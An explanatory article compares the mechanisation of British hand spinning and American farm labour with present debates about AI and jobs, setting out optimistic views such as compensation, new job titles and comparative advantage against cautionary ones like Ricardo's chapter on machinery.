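# Mechanised farming and household spinning as precedents for AI and work

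## Spinning, weaving and farm work before and after the machines

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Two old cases often come up in debates about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will take away work. One is spinning and weaving, which British families did largely at home until factories took over between about 1770 and 1840. The other is farm labour, which occupied about two in five American workers in 1900 and one in fifty in 2000. Some writers argue that the displaced workers, or their children, moved into better jobs. Others point to the decades of poverty that followed for people who lost their work. A third group compares today's workers to farm horses, which had no work left once tractors replaced them.

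### How a household made cloth

Cloth began as loose wool, cotton, or flax, which people made into linen. After cleaning cotton or short wool, a worker carded it by dragging the fibre between two brushes set with wire teeth until it came away in a soft roll. The next step was spinning, which *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods* (Munro, 2012), a set of lecture notes in economic history, divides into three motions. The spinner draws out the fibres, twists them together to give the yarn strength, and winds the yarn onto a spindle.

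Household spinners put cotton through the wheel twice. Edward Baines (1835), in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, described a woman who held a carded roll to the spindle, turned the wheel with one hand and drew out the cotton with the other. This made a thick, barely twisted cord called a roving, which she then spun again into yarn. The wheel made one thread at a time, and Baines thought the method extremely slow.

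The weaver stretched strong yarns, the warp, along the length of a loom and passed a softer yarn, the weft, across them with a shuttle. A foot treadle pulled alternate warp yarns apart so that the shuttle could go over some and under others. Women did most of the work of cutting and sewing the cloth into clothes and mending them, nearly always without pay.

Spinning with a hand-held spindle took around 85% of the labour in textiles, the historian Bret Devereaux estimates in ACOUP's *Clothing, How Did They Make It?*. The spinning wheel, which reached Europe in the thirteenth century, made a spinner about three times as fast, and later versions with a treadle were faster still, but one weaver could still use yarn faster than several spinners could make it. Virginia Postrel calculates in The Wall Street Journal's *The World-Changing Technology of Textiles* (2020) that the denim in one pair of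 jeans contains about 6 miles of cotton yarn, which would have taken the best hand spinners about 100 hours to make.

Only women and children spun. In her survey of women's work in the period, the economic historian Joyce Burnette notes that both sexes wove on handlooms, though men outnumbered women, and that men kept the skilled work of combing wool and finishing cloth for themselves. Estimates of how many spinners it took to supply one weaver range from five, the usual figure in Munro's notes, to Burnette's "as many as ten" and Postrel's twenty. They presumably differ because weavers of different cloths needed different yarn, and fine yarn takes longer to spin than coarse.

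### Spinning for the clothier

Some of this spinning clothed the spinner's own family. Economists call unpaid work for one's own household *home production*, and work for pay or for sale *market work*. A woman could do both at the same wheel on the same day. By the eighteenth century a great deal of British spinning was market work. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that Britain had about 700,000 spinners around 1770, or 8% of its population. No census counted them, and other estimates are higher, but on any of these estimates spinning was probably the largest employment outside agriculture.

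Most of these women worked under the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied materials to people who worked at home for piece rates, or pay per unit produced. Burnette explains that fibre was expensive and few textile workers could afford their own. In the Lancashire trade that Munro describes, a merchant called a clothier supplied flax and raw cotton on credit to a master weaver. The weaver gave the fibre to women, who carded and spun it and brought back yarn. He wove the yarn, usually on his own loom, and the clothier took the cloth to sell. Wool could pass through more hands. *Handspinners of the Later Middle Ages and Renaissance* (2013) traces it from a draper, whose mostly female employees sorted, washed and greased it, to carders or combers, then spinners, then the women who wound the yarn for the loom. It then went to weavers, fullers and dyers, who were more often men.

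Spinners' pay was low, and the merchant could change the rate. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider examine the account books of Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier of the 1740s and 1750s. In one of these books, Griggs quoted a rate of about 10 pence per pound of wool but paid just over 7. In most years from 1747 to 1759, he deducted a penny or two from the standard price. One of his spinners, a Widow Watson, brought in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks from August 1758, nearly always a pound or two at a time. At 7 pence a pound, she would have earned about £1 17s in that time.

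From these records, Humphries and Schneider also found that only the very best spinners managed 4 pounds a week, less than the pound a day that historians had often repeated. They found that married women spun at most about a quarter less than single women. Many wives must therefore have spun all day, rather than fitting it in between other chores.

The clothier could not watch the spinners work, so if one wound fewer yards onto the reel than he was paying for, he could only catch her after the yarn came back. According to Styles's *Spinners and the Law*, this fraud was as old as the large-scale worsted industry, which made smooth cloth from combed wool. Between 1777 and 1791 Parliament set up semi-official industrial police in nearly a third of the English counties to detect it.

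In return, spinning offered work at the right time of year. Farmers hired women mainly around the harvest. Burnette finds that women rarely worked on farms in winter, and that outside the harvest they averaged about four days a week when they worked at all. In *Stranded spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider (2018) describe how families stopped spinning when the corn was ripe and took it up again in the cold months, although a woman could spin only when the local agent sent her fibre. They compare the arrangement to a modern zero-hours contract. In some months there was no other paid work, so the income was worth more to a poor family than its size suggests.

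### The machines

Munro argues that foreign trade prompted the invention of the spinning machines. English merchants wanted an all-cotton cloth that could compete with India's, and English wheels could not make a cotton thread strong enough for the warp. Textbooks often credit John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 instead, because it let weavers work faster and so left the spinners further behind. Munro rejects this explanation because inventors were already trying to mechanise spinning in the 1720s, and cotton weavers took up the shuttle only much later.

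James Hargreaves, who claimed to have invented the spinning jenny in 1764, patented it in 1770. It let one person turn a row of spindles with a single wheel. Early jennies had about eight spindles and later ones up to a hundred. The jenny was cheap, needed no outside power and fitted in a cottage, but its yarn was strong enough only for weft. *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry* (1783) recalls that twelve spindles seemed a great affair at first. Adults disliked the awkward posture, while children of nine to twelve worked the machine with ease.

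Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769. It drew cotton out between rollers to make a strong, coarse yarn suitable for warp, and in 1771 Arkwright opened a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire to house it. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the jenny's moving carriage with the water frame's rollers. Its yarn was strong and fine, as good as the best from India, and from the 1790s the mule also ran on water power in factories.

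Weaving was mechanised later than spinning. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it jerked and broke the warp threads, and other inventors spent decades improving it before power looms spread in the 1820s and 1830s. Sewing came last, with a machine that Elias Howe patented in the United States in 1846. Isaac Singer made the sewing machine a commercial success in the 1850s. It sewed far faster than a person could by hand and, unlike the mule, was small enough for the home, so it sped up both household and paid sewing.

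The thresher was the first major farm machine to cause trouble. Labourers had spent much of the winter in barns beating grain out of the straw with a flail, a stick with a second stick swinging from its end. In the 1780s the Scottish millwright Andrew Meikle built a workable threshing machine that beat the grain out with a turning drum. Like the spinning machines, it took away work at the time of year when work was scarcest.

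Tractors replaced most of the draught horses on American farms. Ploughing takes more power than any other job in growing wheat, about 60% of the total energy by one estimate, and steam engines should have been able to supply it. *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, an essay on technology and occupations, reports that American farmers could buy steam traction engines by the 1870s but mostly did not. Early ploughing and threshing machines weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost more than a small farm could afford. Henry Ford's petrol-driven Fordson of 1917 weighed a few thousand pounds and cost under $1,000. It could also do many jobs, which mattered because a farmer who still needed horses for half the work saved little by buying an engine for the other half. According to Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture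 and Farm Policy*, American farms had 920,000 tractors in 1930 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over the same years the number of horses and mules fell from 18.7 million to 3 million.

Workers still harvested cotton by hand. In the 1940s, International Harvester began selling a mechanical picker, which pulls the cotton from the open boll with rows of rotating spindles. Mechanical harvesting was routine by the late 1960s.

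### What the machines did to labour

Writers on spinning most often quote the hours of labour it took to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. These figures come from Stanley Chapman's history of the cotton industry, by way of Munro's notes and *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

| Method | Date | Hours per 100 lb of cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning | early 1700s | over 50,000 |
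| Crompton's mule | 1779–80 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule | about 1795 | 300 |
| Automatic mule | 1825 | 135 |

Munro dates the third and fourth machines a few years later, to 1798 and 1800. The first row describes Indian spinners, who made much finer thread than an English cottager did. The trade measured fineness by the count, the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound of yarn. Munro puts yarn from European wheels at a count of about 20 and calls 100 the standard for the very finest yarn. A pound of 100-count yarn is nearly 48 miles long. If Chapman's figure is for yarn that fine, 50,000 hours is roughly 170 yards an hour, not far from the 105 or so that Postrel's estimate for the jeans implies.

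English cotton spinners of the 1750s were much quicker because they spun coarser yarn. Humphries and Schneider found records from Marlborough in Wiltshire, where the parish gave cotton to the poor to spin. The average spinner there finished about 1.5 pounds a week and the top quarter about 4. At sixty hours a week, 100 pounds would have taken the average spinner some 4,000 hours and the faster ones about 1,400. Using 50,000 and 300 hours as the before and after of an English village therefore compares two different products.

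Schneider estimates that spinning productivity rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Prices suggest that it rose most for fine yarn. According to figures by the economic historian Knick Harley, reprinted by Munro, the inflation-adjusted price of fine 100-count yarn fell by 93% between the late 1780s and the mid-1820s, while that of a coarse 18-count weft fell by 79%.

Farming changed more slowly, but by as much. In the United States, the time needed to cultivate an acre of corn fell from 38 hours in 1900 to 2 hours in 1997, according to PBS, and the yield of that acre rose fivefold over the century, so a bushel took roughly one ninety-fifth of the labour. Part of this gain came from fertiliser, pesticide and better seed rather than the tractor. Dimitri and colleagues put agriculture's share of the American workforce at 41% in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and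 1.9% in 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only farmers and farm labourers by occupation, gives slightly lower figures of 33% in 1910 and 1.2% in 2000.

Whether a machine that saves this much labour helps or hurts the people who did the work depends partly on whether it replaces their effort or makes it more valuable. Economists call the first kind of machine a substitute and the second a complement. The same trade can encounter both. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a historian who wrote in 1904 that the jenny "multiplied human hands" while the water frame replaced human skill. Cheap machine-made yarn was also a complement to the work of handloom weavers, who had often stood idle for lack of it.

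Average productivity is output per worker, and marginal productivity is the extra output that one more worker adds. If ten women at ten wheels spin 20 pounds of yarn a week, an eleventh with her own wheel adds 2 pounds, so average and marginal productivity are both 2 pounds. If a mill makes 1,000 pounds a week with five people minding the machines, the average is 200 pounds, but a sixth person with no machine to mind adds almost nothing. What an employer will pay depends on marginal productivity, which automation can lower even as it raises the average.

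Two things can offset the loss of work. If demand is elastic, meaning that people buy a lot more when the price falls, mill owners will build more machines and hire more minders, and other trades that use the yarn will grow too. A technology may also create new tasks, meaning new kinds of work that need people. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks were scarce in Britain until the railways of the 1830s, and not widespread until after about 1850. On that timing, a woman who lost her spinning work in 1790 would have had few new tasks to turn to for about 40 years.

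### Fear of the machines

Automation anxiety, the recurring public fear that new machines will leave many people without work, is at least as old as the spinning jenny, and older in some trades. London silk weavers rioted against machines in 1675. Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005) lists the attacks on spinning machinery. A crowd took apart Hargreaves's first jenny in 1767, and others destroyed more of his machines in 1769. In 1776, workers in the West Country sabotaged almost every kind of machine in the woollen trade. In 1779, a mob around Blackburn smashed every carding engine it could find and every jenny with more than 24 spindles, and rioters wrecked Arkwright's water frames at Chorley.

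The Blackburn rioters left the small jennies alone. A jenny of 24 spindles or fewer could fit in a cottage and earn money for the family that owned it. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee in 1780 that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines mostly in those of the rich. The dispute was at least partly about who would own the machines and where they would stand. Munro writes that there were virtually no protests against mechanised spinning because the women who lost by it were too powerless to protest. That may be true of the years after 1780, but the protests Horn lists show that it is wrong for the years before. Horn also cites the historian Maxine Berg's suggestion that the displacement of women's labour was a main source of the anger in the 1770s.

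Some people tried to restrict the machines by law. Petitioners told Parliament that thousands of families were "pining for want of Employment", and the town of Wigan halted the use of cotton machines powered by water or horses. Parliament investigated but took no action because, according to Postrel, it had decided that the mills were creating new kinds of work. A 1780 booklet proposed a tax on the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks it may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

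The fear spread to other trades. The Luddites broke about 1,000 stocking frames in the English Midlands in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed a large share of England's threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots, which peaked in 1830. Economists also wrote about it, including David Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery in 1821, and John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 warned of technological unemployment but also forecast very short working hours.

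The fear that machines would cause mass unemployment returned in the United States in the early 1960s, as automatic controls spread through factories and unemployment came close to 7% in 1961. President Kennedy said the great domestic challenge of the decade was to keep everyone employed while automation was replacing men. In 1964 the Johnson administration set up a national commission on the subject. By the time it reported in 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4%. Schneider notes that economists who doubt technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment still cite this episode, but disagrees with them.

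In 2026 the worry is about office work. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* reviews the record of farms, factories and computers. It describes AI as driving a fall in white-collar employment that has no clear precedent, and leaves open whether AI will also create more jobs than it destroys. Schneider and Vipond (2023) argued that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only past event on the scale of what is coming.

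The two sides in this argument often mean different things by unemployment. Technological unemployment is loss of work that a technology causes and that other work does not replace within a reasonable time. Suppose a labourer's wife in a Suffolk village around 1800 has spun wool for a clothier every winter since she was a girl, and he stops sending fibre because yarn from the mills is cheaper. If by the next winter she is plaiting straw for hats, as women in a few districts did, she has lost one job to a machine and found another. If she finds no work winter after winter, because the mills are two hundred miles away and hire other workers, she is technologically unemployed. Schneider presents evidence that a great many spinners ended up this way. Americans in the 1960s could check their fears against a monthly unemployment rate. There was no such count in 1800, so historians have had to look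 for women like her in the answers that parishes sent to the Poor Law Commissioners in the 1830s.

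## The view that displaced workers move to other and better work

Economists have given much the same answer to the fear of machines for two and a half centuries. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces it back to James Steuart, who wrote in 1767 that a machine would normally leave people idle only if it was introduced very suddenly, and that the idleness would pass while the gain in output stayed. In 1896 Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, pointed to "a conspicuous increase of employment" in the trades where machinery had improved most. In 1966 President Johnson's commission on automation concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" (Autor, 2015, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*).

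Mokyr and colleagues argue that the Luddites' fears did not come true because the machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a few of the things people do. The machines also created jobs for others, including mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the factories and accountants for firms that had grown much larger. And inventors kept developing new products, some of which became industries that the economists of the day had not foreseen. A displaced handloom weaver's children could work in a cotton mill, but they could also train as engineers or telegraph operators.

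### How cheap food pays for other jobs

The usual example is the fall in American farm work from 41% of the workforce to 2% over the twentieth century. Autor attributes most of this fall to machinery and other technology. Chicago Booth's *History Offers a Reassuring Message on Automation* puts the share at the start of the century at "something like 70 percent", which is far too high.

As farmers grew more, food took up less of a household's income. The household spent the difference on other things, and other people earned a living by providing them. Autor gives the example of the car, which in the 1920s destroyed much of the work of keeping horses and brought in roadside motels and fast food. As people get richer, they also spend more on eating out, cleaning, haircuts and fitness classes, and technology has changed the labour in these services very little.

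Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn $1 a day, and 40 of them farm. Each farmer grows one basket of food a day, so a basket costs $1. Together the workers spend $40 a day on food and $60 on everything else. Then machines let each farmer grow four baskets a day. The price falls to 25 cents, and people eat a quarter more, or 50 baskets a day. Now 12.5 farmers can grow that much, so the other 27.5 have to find other work.

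| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Baskets of food a day | 40 | 50 |
| Price of a basket | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Farm workers | 40 | 12.5 |
| Spending on food | $40.00 | $12.50 |
| Spending on everything else | $60.00 | $87.50 |
| Workers in everything else | 60 | 87.5 |

The households have $27.50 more to spend on other things, enough to pay 27.5 workers at $1 a day. The example ignores the cost of the machines, which some of those workers would build. If people had wanted four times as much food once it cost a quarter as much, the farms would have kept all 40 workers. Demand for cloth came closer to this than demand for food did, because a family can use more shirts long after it has enough bread.

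The second column assumes that the 100 workers still have $100 to spend, but the 27.5 who left the farms earn nothing until someone hires them. At first only 72.5 people have wages. Each of them saves 27.5 cents on food, but the people without wages have stopped buying other things, so spending on everything else rises by only about $3.44, enough for three or four new jobs. If the unemployed manage to keep eating, on savings or relief, and each new worker spends the whole wage, later rounds of hiring eventually add up to 27.5 jobs. After five rounds, about half of the unemployed have work. If people who still have jobs become nervous and save, rehiring takes longer or fails altogether. Johnson's commission also thought that total spending mattered most to how many people lost their jobs and how long they stayed out of work.

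The price of food also has to fall. If the owners of the machines went on charging $1 a basket, they would keep the saving, and the 27.5 would depend on what the owners chose to buy. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The New Domestic Revolution*, Madsen Pirie argues that competition prevents this, because a rival will automate too and undercut anyone who keeps the gain. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only 2 or 3% of the value they create. Autor is less sure, and describes economic models in which one generation of robot owners gets rich while later generations earn less, unless the government taxes the owners and shares the gain.

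American farming passed on a good part of its savings through lower prices. According to Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, the country now grows seven times as much as in 1900 with a third of the farm workers, which makes each worker about 21 times as productive. Farm prices fell by half after inflation. They fell less than the labour needed per unit of output, partly because farmers now buy machines, fuel and fertiliser, which other people are employed to make.

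Even if there are enough new jobs, the people who left the farms may not be able to do them, or may not earn more by doing them. Autor says workers gain when a machine complements their work, and lose when it does the only thing they know how to do. A construction worker who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will see his pay fall. If the new work is easy to take up, so many people may crowd into it that pay hardly rises. Autor's extreme case is American estate agents, whose average earnings didn't rise with house prices because so many new agents joined the trade.

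The cash machine is a favourite example of a machine that made the rest of a job more valuable. Autor reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number in towns and cities by over 40%. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. Bank deregulation encouraged new branches too, so cash machines were not the only cause.

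Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, quotes the essayist David Oks, who points out that teller employment has collapsed since customers began to bank on their phones. Cash machines still left tellers part of their job, but phone banking took away customers' reason to visit the branch. A study of tellers that stopped at 2010 would therefore have been too optimistic about their jobs.

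### The jobs nobody could name

The households in the example have to find something new to buy, and sceptics ask what it will be. Holders of this view reply that nobody could have answered that question in 1900 either. The evidence they cite most often is the share of jobs that are new. In April 2026 Bank of America's economists wrote that 60% of the jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940, as Lichtenberg reports. Edwards (2026), in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*, quotes Goldman Sachs analysts as having already said that only 40% of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago.

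Both figures appear to come from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which uses the US Census Bureau's index of around 30,000 job titles. The Bureau uses the index to classify the jobs people write on their census forms. When clerks keep finding a title that fits nothing in the index, their managers decide whether to add it. The researchers compared each decade's edition with the one before and removed titles that were only new wordings of old ones. The remaining titles included airplane designer (1950) and wind turbine technician (2010), as well as jobs that had little to do with machines, such as tattooer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970) and sommelier (2010). Both Wright brothers gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of the aeroplane in 1910.

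The bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues had to estimate it. If 60 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 30% of its workers as doing new work. Across all occupations, this put roughly 60% of 2018 employment in new work, with 74% among professionals and 46% in factory production. They call the numbers approximate. When they checked the method against the original 1940 census answers, occupations with more new titles had more people working in those titles, but less than proportionally, so 60% may be too high. But the bureau rarely deletes titles that are no longer used, which lowers the estimate.

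A new job title often describes a specialty within an existing occupation. Sommeliers existed long before 2010, when the census first considered them common enough to list. An electrician who installs solar panels is still an electrician. The study therefore supports the claim that most Americans work under job titles that were not in the 1940 index, which is weaker than the claim the banks made. That is still a lot of change, but it doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

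Autor and colleagues also matched the text of US patents to occupations, and separated inventions that do a worker's tasks from inventions that improve or add to what an occupation produces. They found that inventions that did workers' tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new job titles, while those that improved or added to output led to new titles and more employment. New work appeared where demand was growing, for example because the population was changing, and it slowed in occupations that faced competition from Chinese imports. On this evidence, new work for a farm worker displaced by the cotton picker depended on quite different inventions being made at the same time.

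They also found that between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since 1980 it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. So the idea that displaced workers move to better jobs fits the years when most of the remaining farm workers left the land better than it fits the years since. Their results also suggest that inventions that replace workers have cut demand for labour more sharply in the past four decades, and that other inventions have not made up for this, though the researchers warn that their measures are too rough to settle the question.

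Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in October 2025. In *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more*, an interview at the company's developer conference, Cheung (2025) said that a farmer of fifty years ago would not have believed that the internet would create a billion jobs, and asked whether it was worrying that AI might affect a billion office jobs before the new ones arrived. Altman said the comparison made him less worried in one way and more worried in another. He said the farmer would decide that what the two of them did all day was "not real work", because a farmer keeps people alive and an office worker would seem to be "playing a game to fill your time". He said we might feel the same about the jobs of the future, but the people doing them would still find them meaningful.

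The remark got bad press. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out*, took it as telling people not to mind losing their jobs because the jobs were fake anyway. Shein (2025), in *Sam Altman*, reported that Altman had called internet jobs "not real work", but he had attributed those words to the farmer and added that his own job felt real to him. Most of the coverage left out the end of his answer, where he said that the social contract might change a lot, especially if the transition was fast. He said he had short-term worries about the transition but was "so willing to bet on human drives being what they are".

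This view is fairly described as a bet. Nobody in 1900 could name the jobs of 2000, which is a good reason to distrust people who say there will be no new jobs, but it is not evidence that there will be enough of them. A farmer from 1900 would also have been a better example than one from fifty years before 2025, because by 1975 about one American worker in twenty-five still farmed and many people already worked in offices.

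Mokyr and colleagues have a stronger reason for confidence, which economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a robot bakes ten times as fast as a person and cuts hair twice as fast, and robots are scarce. It makes sense to keep the robots baking and let people cut hair, even though a robot would be better at both, because every hour a robot spent on haircuts would mean much less bread. Mokyr and colleagues therefore reject as "nonsensical" the idea that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything, and they expect most people to go on having useful work. But the argument depends on robots being scarce, and it sets no lower limit on what the hairdresser earns. They concede that some workers' wages may need topping up. They also find it "frighteningly plausible" that AI will break with the past, because earlier machines could not reason, read or make snap decisions.

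### How fast machines spread

Workers are more likely to find other work if their jobs disappear slowly. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) argues that new technology has never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time, and that AI would be the first to do so if it did. The article relies on the economist Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300. It reasons that if new machines raise output that slowly, they can't be destroying jobs very quickly.

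The article also describes a slow decline in farm work. Agriculture's share of England's workforce has fallen gradually since the sixteenth century, and in America tractors took generations to displace farm workers. Faster change has not always been harmful, either. At times in the mid-twentieth century, workers shifted between American industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, and many people remember those years fondly. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) likewise find that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period for American occupations in nearly 150 years. Nearly half of workers held blue-collar production or manual jobs in 1960, compared with only 20% now.

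The Economist says that Britain's mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s, that unemployment was generally modest, and that the number of people in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. But Britain's population nearly tripled over the same century, so there were about as many jobs per head at the end as at the start.

The hand spinners are a bigger problem for the article. Schneider estimates that there were 700,000 spinners around 1770, equal to about one-sixth of The Economist's figure of 4.5 million workers. Most of that work disappeared within a couple of generations. The mix of jobs may appear to have changed little before the 1850s because the people who counted jobs paid little attention to women working at home. Slow overall growth did not protect the spinners either. Spinning productivity rose more than a hundredfold while growth in the whole economy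 stayed under Gordon's ceiling. A limit on overall growth makes it unlikely that most trades will disappear at once, but one trade can still disappear quickly.

The Economist says that in a real break with the past, American output per person would grow faster than 2.5% a year while real wages stayed weak and profits jumped, and many industries would lose a lot of jobs at the same time. It expects this to show up first in a recession, because American firms have made nearly all their cuts to routine jobs during recessions. Its editorial from the same week, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), urged governments to set up a safety net even though the apocalypse "is not here yet".

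### Work that people were glad to lose

Another version of the view holds that much of the lost work was not worth keeping. Virginia Postrel makes this case about women's work in the Star Tribune's *Women's history reveals how liberation follows when technology 'destroys jobs'* (2021). Medieval women spent hours a day pounding and grinding grain until water mills took over, and they used the time saved to spin. Spinning mills later replaced hand spinning, which was slow and badly paid. Young women in New England went to work in the new mills for wages of their own, and some became labour leaders. Steam printing made books and magazines cheap enough for women to make a living by writing. *Jane Eyre* earned Charlotte Brontë 25 times her salary as a governess.

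The sewing machine cut the time to make a shirt from about 14 hours to one. Postrel quotes an Ohio journalist, Samuel Rockwell Reed, who jokingly calculated in 1888 that each machine "deprives 25 children and five widows of bread". He added that the steel needle had been just as bad, since a man with only bone needles might have kept three or four wives busy on his clothes. Postrel concludes that it is easy to create jobs by making work "harder and slower", and that wealth and freedom come from making it faster.

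Postrel's argument is strongest on unpaid work. One version of the column, headed *How Job-Killing Technologies Liberated Women*, cites an essayist of 1870 who complained of the old saying that "A woman's time is nothing". If a woman spins all winter to clothe her own children, cheap yarn frees that time without costing her any wages. Few people would want to go back to washing laundry by hand, which took four hours for a load that an electric machine washes in 41 minutes. Quillette's *Why Tech Is Feminist* (2026) extends the argument to telephones and IVF, and Pirie extends it to AI. He expects robots to free everyone from dull work as the washing machine freed housewives, who moved into paid jobs, education and politics.

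Paid work is harder to fit into this view. Postrel quotes the travel writer Arthur Young, who found in 1768 that spinners in northern England could always get work if they wanted it. When the mills took over spinning, women who had sold their yarn lost that income, however small. The wives who lost their winter earnings in English villages were different people from the young women who gained independence in New England's mills. Even the washing machine took paid work from some people. Postrel mentions that badly paid shop girls sent their laundry out before it arrived, so somebody was earning a living by washing it. Philipp Ager and Davide Coluccia have studied whether seamstresses as a group gained from the sewing machine, as Conversable Economist's *Did the Sewing Machine Reduce the Workload for Women* (2026) reports.

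### What a falling share leaves out

The fall from 41% to 2% took a hundred years, so the figures compare two different sets of people. They would be the same whether every farm worker had moved to a better job or every one had died poor and their grandchildren had done well.

Mokyr and colleagues accept much of this. They call the handloom weavers' decline "a one-generation affair", which is more reassuring about the weavers' children than about the weavers themselves. The American labour economist Ewan Clague wrote more bluntly of such a problem in 1935 that, in time, "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death". By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. Mokyr and colleagues' examples are weavers, frame knitters and wool-croppers, and they do not discuss the hand spinners, who were more numerous.

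Defenders of the view can answer that many people left farming by choice. Marian Tupy writes that most people who moved from the countryside to the factories went willingly, for higher pay, more independence and a livelier life. PBS gives a more mixed account of American farms after 1950. Some small farmers gave up because they could not compete, and droughts, high interest rates and price swings pushed out others. But some left for jobs that opened nearby as industry spread into rural areas.

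A farm workforce can also shrink without any farmer changing jobs, if farmers' children take up other work. The 40 farmers in the example might each work for 40 years, with one retiring every year. If the fourfold rise in output takes 40 years, all 40 retire and the farms need only 12.5 replacements, so hardly anyone has to change jobs. If it takes ten years, only ten retire, and another 17.5 have to leave in mid-career even if no young person goes into farming.

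If most of the decline in farm work came from farmers' children choosing other work, it did less harm than one would expect from its size. But it is also poor evidence that displaced workers find new jobs, because few workers were displaced. Agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 16% to 4% between 1945 and 1970, fast enough that some people probably had to leave in mid-career. These figures don't show how many there were or what they did next.

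## The view that the transition did lasting harm

Writers who take the cautionary view usually accept that machines made most people richer in the end. They are more concerned with the people who were working when the machines arrived, many of whom lost income or independence and died before conditions improved. They see these losses as more than bad luck, because the way employers set wages does not guarantee workers a share of what a machine adds.

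### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of his time, told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, explaining why he had believed this and why he no longer did.

He had reasoned that if machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and people bought only twice as many, the stocking trade would lay off half its workers. But the money that used to employ them would still exist, and its owner, wanting to earn something with it, would hire them to make another product. They would earn the same wages as before and have cheaper goods to spend them on.

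In 1821 Ricardo decided that he had been wrong to assume that a country's net and gross income always rose together. Net income is the rent and profit that landlords and capitalists receive. Gross income is everything the country produces, including the food and other goods that support its workers. As a counterexample, he imagined a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on wages. Each year his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, of which he consumes £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine.

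| Year | Paid in wages | Necessities produced | Consumed by the owner | Left for next year's wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | £13,000 | £15,000 | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| Building the machine | £13,000 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |
| Using the machine | £5,500 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |

In Ricardo's example, an owner who installs a machine still takes £2,000 a year, and his buildings, machine and wage money still add up to £20,000. But he can now employ fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often hurt them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

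The same chapter describes a farmer with 100 men who might find that he could grow more by giving the food of 50 of them to horses. He would gain, and the 50 men would have to hope that a factory or a rich household hired them.

Ricardo then gave reasons not to worry too much. He had supposed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions came gradually, and owners mostly paid for machines out of new savings, not out of money already used for wages. Cheaper goods would also let owners save more, and he expected these savings to soon exceed what the workers had lost. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody in Britain.

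Readers have therefore taken opposite lessons from the chapter. *Retrospectives* (Hollander 2019) describes how Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch thought it supported workers who opposed machines, while John Stuart Mill and, much later, John Hicks thought it answered their objections. McCulloch argued against the chapter with the compensation theory, which applies the argument that cheap food pays for other jobs to goods of every kind (Ishii 2019, *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*).

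Scholars also disagree about what kind of harm Ricardo had in mind. The encyclopedia entry *The Machinery Question* points out that his argument would work even if the new machines were identical to the old ones, so long as the owner built them without any extra saving. On that reading, workers suffer because the owner has moved money from wages to equipment, and it matters little what the equipment does. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found two sets of assumptions under which his basic example works. So a machine can leave workers worse off, but the example doesn't show how often this happens.

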